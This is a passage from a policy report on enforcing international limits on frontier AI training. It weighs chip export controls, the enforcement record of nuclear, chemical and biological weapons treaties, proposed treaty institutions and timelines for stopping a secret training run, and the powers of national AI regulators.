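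The cost of enforcement matters as much as the delay. Suppose it costs $1 million a year to watch each of 100 potential violators. If their number doubles every year, the annual cost rises from $100 million to $3.2 billion in five years. Sytsma therefore recommends methods whose cost grows slowly as the number of actors rises. Supervising factories is one such method because a few plants supply every buyer, whereas the cost of investigating smugglers one at a time rises with their number.

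Sytsma concludes that controls can delay the spread of a capability but may not contain it permanently. Governments should use the delay to guard the other inputs needed to cause harm, which might include laboratory materials for a biological weapon, since these may stay scarce after the models have become common. This is good advice against misuse, but it helps much less against loss of control, where the model itself is the danger and there may be no further input to withhold. A government worried about loss of control would have to use the delay to reach an agreement or solve the technical problem.

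### Whether controls create a rival supply

The most common objection to export controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes opponents who expect strict controls to produce competing technology that may eventually overtake America's. They would rather sell American chips everywhere and make them the world's standard. The Cold War gives some grounds for pessimism. The American Action Forum notes that Western export controls delayed the Soviet bloc's technological development but did not stop it from acquiring the technology.

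Chinese production is still small. One forecast for 2026 was that China would add the equivalent of about 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, with a 90 per cent range of 150,000 to 600,000. Huawei's chips would supply about a quarter of that, or about 200,000 H100-equivalents, since a B300 is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100. By comparison, Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

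China can probably make processors in quite large numbers, but it lacks the high-bandwidth memory to go with them. The memory maker CXMT is expanding, so output could rise substantially in 2027 and 2028.

Chip quality is a second constraint. Chris McGuire, a former American official, estimated that the best US chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and expected the gap to reach 17 times by 2027, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act. At that ratio, Huawei would need 17 million chips to match one million American ones, and each chip would need memory.

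Defenders of the controls also deny that relaxing them would keep China dependent. Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* describes a two-track strategy in which Beijing funds domestic chips while Chinese companies buy the best American ones they can get. When Washington offered the H200, Chinese officials did not rush to approve imports and told AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for running finished models, which they would not have done if they had only wanted to buy American chips.

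This reply is convincing about Beijing's intentions but less so about speed. Controls may still have brought Chinese factories extra customers and money, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them. The present gap shows that any such effect has not yet made up for the lost imports. Still, the benefit to Washington may be modest. Ahmed (2026) writes in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models may lag by up to nine months.

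For a future treaty, a separate Chinese supply chain matters more than a lag of some months. A registry that starts at TSMC would not cover chips made elsewhere, so inspectors would also need access to Chinese chip factories and memory plants, though these would still be few and large. But each time the United States uses the existing choke points to gain an advantage, it gives Beijing another reason to build outside them. The defence bill would add to those reasons. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment.

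China has begun to build its own export controls. On 16 October 2026 it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but not using them through a website or app. The draft also exempts technology that is already public. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

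Controls are harder to apply to AI models than to chips, as an American attempt in June 2026 showed. According to Lawfare, the United States applied export controls to an AI model for the first time, and the developer withdrew its models from everyone because it could not sort its users by nationality in real time. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released a model that anyone could download. China's draft avoids the problem of sorting users by leaving online access alone, but this lets foreigners use the models it restricts. Like the American rules, it governs what leaves the country and does not limit what domestic developers may train.

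## How limits on nuclear and chemical weapons have been enforced

Unlike export controls, nuclear and chemical weapons treaties bind states that agreed to the limits. They also offer evidence about a later stage of enforcement, when other governments must respond to a state they believe has broken a limit that most of the world accepts. In most of the well-known cases somebody detected the breach, but other governments responded much less reliably.

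### How the IAEA reaches a finding

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, all members except five recognised nuclear powers promise not to build nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors check that these members use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* explains that the inspectors report to the agency's director general, who passes the report to its Board of Governors, which formally decides whether a state is in breach. If it finds a breach, the Board must call on the state to remedy it and report the case to all IAEA members, the UN General Assembly and the Security Council (Fisher, 2023).

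The Board of Governors of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) consists of 35 governments. Thirteen seats go to states with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's member states elect the other 22 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The IAEA cannot impose sanctions or use force. The Security Council can order either, but any of its five permanent members can veto the decision.

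Findlay (2015) found in *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* that no case by then had followed the simple path in the agency's statute. The statute gives little detail on non-compliance, and governments have been reluctant to say precisely what the term means. In 2003 the agency's staff stopped feeling bound to use it and left that judgement to the Board. The Board has not been consistent. In 2004 South Korea, an American ally, admitted to secret experiments with uranium and plutonium, and the Board expressed concern but made no finding of non-compliance. Findlay defends this flexibility because he thinks ambiguous cases need diplomacy, and he doubts that tighter definitions would settle them.

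According to VCDNP (2022), a research centre in Vienna, the agency had reported six states for non-compliance by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria. Romania's new government itself disclosed the violations, which took place under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu, and the finding against Iraq came after a war. The next table shows how long the other four cases took.

| State | Evidence emerged | Board's finding | First Security Council sanctions over the nuclear programme |
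|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | July 1992 | April 1993 | October 2006, after a nuclear test |
| Iran | August 2002 | September 2005 | December 2006 |
| Libya | December 2003 | March 2004 | None, because Libya disarmed |
| Syria | April 2008 | June 2011 | None |

The fastest finding against an uncooperative state took about nine months. A thousand H100s could break MIRI's proposed ban on training in 29 days.

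### Iraq: a strike, inspections and a mistaken war

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad that was under IAEA safeguards. Fuhrmann reports in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, said Iraq would otherwise have built "three, four, five bombs". The Security Council unanimously condemned the attack in Resolution 487 and called on Israel to open its own nuclear sites to the IAEA, but imposed no penalty.

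The raid destroyed the reactor, but it may have made Iraq more dangerous. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) reconstructs the programme from new Iraqi sources and concludes that the attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but forced it onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at the country's main nuclear centre, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. Braut-Hegghammer judges that ten years after the raid, Iraq was on the verge of being able to build a bomb.

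The raid alone clearly did not end the danger, though its defenders can reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. The dispute depends on whether Saddam would have started a weapons programme without the raid, which cannot be fully settled from archives.

The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections after it did far more. American aircraft bombed many nuclear sites during the war but missed others, partly because, as Fuhrmann notes, the US government did not know they existed. Afterwards the Security Council made the ceasefire conditional on intrusive inspections, which few governments would accept without first losing a war. The inspectors found and dismantled a large enrichment programme that routine IAEA visits had missed.

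Iraq gained little from disarming. Crippling sanctions stayed in place, as the political scientist Nicholas Miller points out in CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019). Inspectors left in 1998 and returned in late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. By March 2003 the IAEA had reported no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and Britain invaded anyway, without a new Security Council authorisation, and the inspectors had no way to make them wait for more evidence. The two governments then found that the weapons programmes they had gone to war over were no longer active.

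### North Korea and Libya

In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that North Korea had separated more plutonium than it had declared. When the agency demanded access to two suspect sites, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. The United States considered bombing North Korea's nuclear plants in 1994, and William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that Washington had been "prepared to risk a war".

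The two governments instead negotiated the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel, reactors and better relations. Miller writes in the CNAS commentary that the freeze held for eight years, but that Washington repeatedly delayed the promised benefits and North Korea then started a secret enrichment programme. The deal collapsed in 2002, and North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006.

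Sanctions have not reversed North Korea's nuclear weapons program. *From Crisis to Opportunity* (Millar, Lopez and colleagues, 2020) describes nearly three decades of sanctions and reports limited success when they were combined with economic and political incentives. By 2021 North Korea had gone four years without a nuclear test but was still expanding its capacity to produce weapons, according to the Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021). In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

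Libya is the main success. It had bought centrifuges, which enrich uranium, from a smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. In October 2003, while Libya was already in secret talks with the United States and Britain, the two governments arranged the seizure of a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. In December Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and it let inspectors and American teams remove the equipment. Analysts still disagree about how much years of sanctions, the offer of normal relations and the invasion of Iraq each contributed to the decision.

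In 2011, eight years after Libya disarmed, the United States backed a NATO air campaign that helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Qaddafi. Miller argues that such reversals weaken every later threat of sanctions, because a threat deters only if the target expects to escape punishment by complying. Suppose sanctions would cost a government 100 units, and it expects them with probability 0.8 if it builds a weapon and 0.6 if it does not. The threat then adds only

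100 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 20 units

to the cost of building the weapon. Making the sanctions harsher would help less than lifting them reliably when a state complies.

### Syria's reactor and its chemical weapons

In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. Syria bulldozed the remains, apparently to keep the IAEA from learning more. Fuhrmann notes that few leaders condemned the raid. The IAEA's Board reported Syria to the Security Council in 2011, which took no action.

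Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons after the United States threatened to use force. In August 2013, rockets carrying sarin, a nerve agent, killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States prepared air strikes. Russia, Syria's ally, then agreed on a disarmament plan with the United States. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, and by mid-2014 it had handed over about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals. The planned strikes could hardly have destroyed that much as safely. Russian support mattered as much as the threat, because it gave Syria's government a way to comply and stay in power.

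But Syria had not declared its whole chemical weapons programme. In April 2017 its air force attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin. The United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the airbase involved, and later that year Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation that had blamed Syria. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which runs inspections under the convention, could only suspend some of Syria's rights as a member, which it did in 2021. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the OPCW said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been part of the programme.

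The convention also provides for challenge inspections. According to Wasil and colleagues, these can begin within 12 hours of notification, and the accused state cannot refuse them. But no government requested one in the convention's first 25 years. Most of the draft AI agreements rely on challenge inspections, and the right to demand one is of little use if governments are unwilling to make the accusation.

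### Iran

An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear sites in August 2002. Three years later the IAEA's Board found Iran in non-compliance. It also found, as the Arms Control Association notes, that the case raised questions "within the competence of the Security Council". But it waited until February 2006 to report Iran to the Council. The Council imposed sanctions that December and tightened them until 2010.

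Iran faced sabotage as well as sanctions. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 and widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant. Outside analysts estimated that Iran had to replace about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 centrifuges. It did so within months, and its stock of enriched uranium kept growing.

Negotiation achieved more for a time. In 2015 Iran accepted extensive inspections and tight limits on enrichment, including a cap of 3.67 per cent, and six powers agreed to lift sanctions. The IAEA verified that Iran was complying, but the United States withdrew in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions. Iran then gradually exceeded the limits. By June 2025 it held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten bombs if enriched further, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency.

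The deal was drafted so that a veto could not block the return of UN sanctions. If any party complained of a serious breach, sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions formally returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and the voting rule could not make them apply the sanctions. A year later the UN committee responsible for sanctions was paralysed, as Kossaify reported in *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

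By then Israel and the United States had turned to force. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board again found Iran in non-compliance. Israel attacked the next day, and American bombers later joined. A second, much larger war began on 28 February 2026, two days after talks in Geneva ended with an agreement to keep negotiating, according to the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*. The legality of both attacks is disputed.

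The strikes damaged enrichment plants, but they also left inspectors unable to monitor the programme. The IAEA has had no access to the key sites since June 2025, and nobody outside Iran can say with confidence where the enriched uranium is. The IAEA's Board referred the case to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions (Gauquelin and Zappei, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). Russia and China voted against the referral and can veto any new sanctions. In October the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, was still urging Iran to let inspectors in (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026).

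### What the statistics add

Sanctions against nuclear proliferation may work better than their record suggests. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) studied a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, a new data set of American sanctions, and case studies of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible by writing it into law, sanctions had failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting them.

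Suppose, for example, that ten governments want a nuclear bomb. Eight depend on American trade and protection, and the threat of sanctions stops them from starting. The other two can manage without the United States, so they start programmes and continue them under sanctions. Anyone who looks only at the sanctions imposed sees two failures out of two, although the threat of sanctions prevented eight of ten possible programmes.

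It is hard to tell how much sanctions deterred states from seeking nuclear weapons. Saunders, Coe and colleagues (2019) praise the argument about sanctions in Miller's later book, but one reviewer notes that supplier countries were also tightening controls on nuclear exports from the mid-1970s, so the effects are difficult to separate. The threat of sanctions may also be weakening. Miller (2024), in *The Future of Nuclear Proliferation after the War in Ukraine*, warns that states are learning to insulate their economies and that some no longer trust the United States to keep a bargain. Still, he counts only one new nuclear power every seven years on average, and none in the 15 years before he wrote.

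States also do not sanction all violators equally. Kaplow (2015) used membership of non-proliferation agreements to estimate how strongly each state supports the non-proliferation regime. He found that the membership record of a state seeking nuclear weapons significantly affects whether other states pursue burdensome enforcement against it. In his account, enforcers treat that record as evidence of whether pressure would change the state's behaviour.

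Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. An attack was more likely if the two states had a history of violent conflict. The estimated coefficient is 2.845 (standard error 1.006), with a plausible range of roughly 0.8 to 4.9, so the direction of the effect is fairly certain but its size is not. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that fear of retaliation or international condemnation did little to deter states that felt threatened enough.

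*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks on nuclear programmes between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective because they often missed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were. The successful strikes came well before the target was close to a bomb, when the legal justification for an attack is weakest.

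With only 16 attacks, a few unusual cases could change the result, so it helps to understand why the effects vary. Braut-Hegghammer argues in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* that a state with a small programme may find rebuilding too expensive, while a state that has mastered the whole production process can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent. She warned in 2011 that attacking Iran could speed up its pursuit of a weapon. Without inspections, outsiders can't yet tell whether she was right.

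### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of biological weapons, but the states that joined it did not agree on how to check compliance. Wasil and colleagues note that it provides for no inspections and has no inspectorate like the IAEA. Members exchange information voluntarily and consult each other about suspected breaches.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff in institutes that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to inspect the site. Proof came only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. Russian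 President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, but no state imposed a significant penalty for it.

This case is a reason for caution about relying on whistleblowers. If each of the 20,000 employees had a one in 1,000 chance each month of exposing the programme, as in the earlier example of a secret data centre, there would have been about 20 leaks a month. Instead, the programme went about 15 years without a senior defector. The same secret police watched all the employees, who rarely travelled abroad, so their decisions were not independent. Only a state with similar control over its engineers could expect the same secrecy today.

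Members of the Biological Weapons Convention later negotiated an inspection system, but the United States rejected it in 2001, partly because inspectors might learn its companies' trade secrets. AI developers have at least as much confidential information to protect.

### What carries over to AI

These cases suggest that enforcement rarely fails because of poor detection alone. The IAEA detected North Korea's breach in time, and investigators identified Syria's use of sarin, but vetoes or fear of war stopped the Security Council from forcing a solution. An AI agreement that relied on the Council to punish breaches would face the same vetoes, and the two leading AI powers both hold veto power.

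Miller's findings also suggest that penalties would work best as a threat made before a state starts a forbidden project, and against states that depend on the countries making the threat. Most buyers of American chips are dependent in this way, but the United States is not, and China is becoming less so each year.

Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow is a closer comparison for rivals of that size. Wasil and colleagues report that when Russia stopped inspections under the New START treaty, which limited both countries' long-range nuclear weapons, the United States responded by revoking Russian inspectors' visas. Both governments said they would keep to the numerical limits, but the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Their efforts to stop other countries from getting the bomb are a more hopeful precedent. Coe argues in the review of Miller's book that the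 two superpowers worked together on this because each expected to lose if both let their allies have one. The United States and China could have a similar interest in keeping dangerous AI from third parties, even if neither trusted the other to limit itself.

The most important difference between nuclear weapons and AI is physical. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can weigh, sample and seal, and which leaves traces where people have worked with it. An AI chip looks the same whether it is being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' queries. States can also give up nuclear material for good, whereas a developer that hands over a model's weights may have kept a copy. After the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia and could no longer use it.

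A second difference is that accepting limits on AI would require a country to give up more commercial value. A country can have nuclear electricity without nuclear weapons, and the NPT promises its members access to it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. Miller suggests that such programmes attract foreign scrutiny and give a state more to lose from sanctions. Dependence on imported chips might restrain some AI developers in the same way. But AI has no such clear division between civilian and dangerous uses, because the same general-purpose model may be both a company's best product and the thing a treaty bans.

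AI also changes faster than nuclear weapons technology. The amount of uranium a bomb needs has hardly changed in decades, so the IAEA can keep the same standard for years. A limit on training computation has to keep falling, so a body that took three years to reach a finding, as the IAEA's Board did with Iran, might be ruling on a threshold that was long out of date.

The IAEA deals with governments, which ran nearly all nuclear weapons programmes, while private companies build most frontier AI. The Khan network showed that private suppliers can spread forbidden technology even when inspectors are monitoring states. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model for AI because its inspectors routinely visit private chemical plants. However, AI inspectors could not test for listed chemicals as those inspectors do, because a forbidden training run leaves no residue to sample.

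## Institutions that would judge a breach and order a response

Suppose the monitors at a declared data centre cannot account for 12 per cent of last month's chip-hours. The cause might be a secret training run, a faulty sensor or a careless engineer. Somebody has to find the cause, rule on whether the state broke the agreement and, if it did, order a response before any secret run can finish.

Five institutions would share this work. A national regulator needs legal power over its country's own developers, because no international body has police who can enter a data centre. An inspectorate visits sites and collects evidence. A technical body sets the thresholds and lowers them as training methods improve. A dispute procedure gives the accused state a fixed time to answer and determines whose experts examine the evidence. A political body rules on whether the state complied and orders or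 recommends a response.

### Who decides in each design

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, gives political control to an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China. The Council appoints a director-general to run the Coalition Technical Body, which tracks chips, sets technical rules and coordinates inspections. If delay would be dangerous, the director-general can change a training threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both governments approve it.

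The Council takes all proactive decisions by consensus, so either the American or the Chinese government can block them. This makes the training rules stricter, since a run above 10²² FLOP cannot start until an American and a Chinese inspector at the site have both approved it in writing. But it weakens enforcement, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of both governments and either could block one on its own territory. The consensus rule presumably also covers a ruling that a party has broken the agreement, which would let either government veto a ruling against itself.

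MIRI based its proposed challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but did not copy the convention's voting rule. Under that rule, an inspection goes ahead unless at least 31 members of a 41-member council, a three-quarters majority, vote within 12 hours to stop it.

The draft allows the Council to admit more members, but under consensus each new member is another possible veto. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five members would support a justified finding with probability 0.8, independently of the others. The chance that all five support it is

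0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33,

while the chance that at least three do is 0.94. The IAEA's Board can decide by majority, which is how it referred Iran to the Security Council in September over Russian and Chinese opposition. But the two leading AI powers would probably refuse to join a body that could outvote them about their own laboratories.

MIRI seems to expect the United States and China to judge each other. Under its draft, the technical body must pass everything it learns to both, unfiltered, and each runs its own verification effort. A party with credible evidence may also act alone as a last resort, and the Council reviews the action afterwards. So between these two countries, the draft is more a way to exchange evidence than a court. It would work better against a third country, where the two governments could agree to act within days.

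The Conditional AI Safety Treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend relies on a network of national AI safety institutes to decide whether a model's development must pause. The treaty has no voting rule and no deadlines, so it is unclear what would happen if the British institute judged an American model too dangerous and the American institute disagreed. Some tests require security clearance and deep access to the model, and an institute may be able to run these only on models from its own country, in which case the others would have to accept its results. In practice, each institute would be the main judge of its own country's companies, and a government that disliked the verdict could delay the pause, which only it could enforce.

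More countries are building the institutes this plan needs. LawAI reports that Germany is creating one inspired by the UK's, in line with a 2024 commitment to support such institutes and build networks between them.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions instead of firms or projects. It would check whether a country's rules meet international standards and whether its regulator enforces them. GovAI's *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* compares this to the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and money laundering. Jurisdictions without a certificate would lose valuable trade. In the weaker version, each country chooses whether to restrict trade with them. In the stronger version, a country must write the trade restrictions into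 its own law to get a certificate, so penalties would apply without any government having to vote for them.

Certification is too slow to interrupt a training run. The Financial Action Task Force, the anti-money-laundering body, decides by consensus at meetings held three times a year, and usually gives a country with serious failings about a year to improve before listing it. Certification is better at ensuring that every country has a regulator able to act quickly. However, it would cover only civilian AI, so a government could train a forbidden model in a military laboratory and keep its certificate.

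| Design | Who decides | Who can block | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | The United States and China, by consensus | Either of them | 5 days to answer a concern and 24 hours to admit inspectors, but no deadline for a ruling |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | National institutes judge the model, and the state enforces a pause | In practice, the developer's own government | No deadlines |
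| Jurisdictional certification | An international organisation certifies each country | In the weaker version, any trading partner can decline to impose the penalty | Probably a year or more, if it works like the money-laundering body |

Martin and Kelly (2026), two law professors writing for the website Just Security, argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each of the two leading powers, the United States and China. In a sequel, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, they argue that constraints on developing and deploying frontier AI can be verified, reported and independently audited.

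If that account of the incentives is right, a judge matters less, because each government mainly needs reassurance that the other is holding back. An audit can provide that without a vote that anyone could block, and could do so as soon as the auditors report. But an audit cannot order a developer to stop. If one government came to believe that it could win a race, its rival would learn from an unfavourable audit that the agreement was failing, and would then have to decide for itself how to respond.

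### A timeline for a disputed run

MIRI's draft has the most detailed timetable. A state must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the Council then calls for a challenge inspection, the state must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Until the inspectors enter, officials can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it.

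The next table applies these rules to a case in which monitors notice a secret training run on its tenth day. The draft sets no time limit for several steps, so the table uses fairly optimistic guesses for their lengths.

| Day | Step | Where the interval comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The run begins | |
| 10 | Monitors notice it and the accuser raises a concern | Guess |
| 15 | The accused state denies a breach | Draft (5 days) |
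| 18 | The Council approves an inspection | Guess (3 days) |
| 19 | Inspectors enter | Draft (24 hours) |
| 26 | Inspectors report | Guess (7 days) |
| 31 | The Council finds a breach | Guess (5 days) |
| 32 | The site shuts down | Guess (1 day) |

A thousand H100s would have finished a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, MIRI's limit, three days before the shutdown. A three-month run on 100,000 H100s would be only about a third complete at the shutdown, but it would already have used 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 110 times the limit. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so the Council would also have to find and destroy those copies. The draft sets deadlines for only six of the 22 days between the accusation and the shutdown. MIRI says the five-day deadline may need to be shorter, but even halving it would save less than three days, and a deadline for the Council could save more.

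At the IAEA's pace, the response would come too late. The agency's fastest finding against an uncooperative state took about nine months. A similar delay here would put the ruling around day 284, more than six months after the three-month run ended. Nine months might be just fast enough for the loosest proposed cap, because 100,000 H100s would need about 289 days to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

Daley's article in War on the Rocks proposes that the parties agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what consequences follow. This could save time, because the Council would then have to decide only whether the facts matched the definition.

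Pausing the work first and arguing afterwards would save more time. In MIRI's draft, the technical body can already order a pause if its monitoring of a declared run reveals worrying abilities or behaviour. If it could also do so whenever a site's records were inconsistent, the thousand-chip run would stop on about day 11, when it was less than 40 per cent complete.

A mistaken pause costs money, but perhaps not much compared with the danger. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 H100s for 22 days costs about $10.6 million. Suppose only 8 per cent of alarms are real, as in the earlier example of a satellite search. There would be 11.5 false alarms for every real one, so pausing on every alarm would be worthwhile if a completed breach did more than

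11.5 × $10.6 million ≈ $120 million

of damage. Anyone who believes that a breach could kill millions of people would accept that cost easily.

The greater risk is that a government could repeatedly accuse its rival just to keep the rival's data centres idle. MIRI's draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country. If each came with a 22-day pause, they could add up to 440 days of lost work across the inspected sites. The agreement would therefore need a penalty for groundless accusations, or a rule that the accuser pays for the lost time.

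### What national institutes can do today

Every design depends on national bodies that can test models and stop developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes an "expertise-authority gap" in the United States and China, where the officials who know how to test frontier models often have no power over them and the agencies with power often lack the expertise to test them.

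The main American body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It has more experience testing frontier models than any other part of the government, and has voluntary agreements to evaluate models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and xAI. CAISI cannot license a model or block its release. Congress gave its predecessor up to $10 million in 2024. The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly.

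An executive order of June 2026 created a classified process for testing AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. It encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days of access before releasing a model. This access is voluntary and begins after training has ended, by which time any breach of a training limit would already have happened.

The US government has nevertheless shown that it can stop a model from being used. Rasser's *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026) reports that two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June because of government action. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the administration effectively restricted Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. The government acted quickly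 even though, as Asia Society points out, no agency was clearly responsible for deciding when a model's abilities should trigger a review. Its order to Anthropic was the June export control described earlier, which did not limit training.

The UK's AI Security Institute is better funded than CAISI, with about £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025. But it tests models with the developers' cooperation and cannot order developers to stop.

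The European Union has the strongest written powers. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* notes that the European Commission is the sole enforcer of the Act's rules for AI models. The Commission does this work through its AI Office, which had more than 125 staff in 2025. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, and it can have a model withdrawn from the European market. An American company would lose customers if its model were withdrawn, but it could keep training models in the United States. The Commission may also learn of problems late because, as LawAI explains, the Act's definition of a serious incident can miss one that causes no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that add serious cybersecurity breaches.

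In China, the Cyberspace Administration requires security assessments from developers of large language models and runs the registration system for clearing generative AI services. Asia Society writes that the country still lacks a body with clear authority to evaluate frontier risks. CAISI's closest counterpart in international talks is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of institutions that does not test models itself, although several of its members do. The foreign ministry represents China in AI talks but cannot direct the security, industrial and military agencies that would have to carry out an agreement.

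Chinese regulators are also less independent of the government. *Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a critique of Miotti's treaty plan, warns that these regulators may lack the power or incentive to enforce national law consistently, let alone a treaty. It cites civil nuclear power as a more hopeful precedent. There, IAEA inspectors work alongside two Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries, and the arrangement still provides technical checks on compliance.

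These regulators mostly have no authority over military projects. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) reports that the EU's AI Act excludes systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, and that other countries have similar exclusions. Separate and often unpublished rules apply to these systems. An international limit that covered the training of military AI would therefore need new national laws, even in Europe.

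An international inspectorate would have to grow from almost nothing. MIRI's draft cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a precedent, which keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. If the United States and China each posted two people at every data centre above 10 megawatts, they would need roughly 1,300 to 5,300 inspectors, given the 335 to 1,325 such sites estimated earlier. The IAEA employs about 2,500 people in all. Not all of those data centres hold AI chips, but many smaller ones do, and MIRI would monitor clusters far below 10 megawatts.

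### The bills before Congress

Three proposals in the US Congress would supply some of the missing authority by setting up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would leave stricter state laws in place, and none had become law by early December.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator would have no fixed rule to cite when justifying a decision to block a model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden on developers by requiring them to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

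The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, goes furthest. It would station government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable if their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended.

The difference between blocking a release and blocking training matters for an international agreement. If regulators block the sale of a finished model, the developer can still use it internally, and thieves can still copy its weights. The SAFE AI Act's limit on the pace of progress comes closest to the restrictions in the draft treaties. But most of the Act's measures would take effect 18 months after passage, which would be mid-2028 even if Congress passed it in January 2027.

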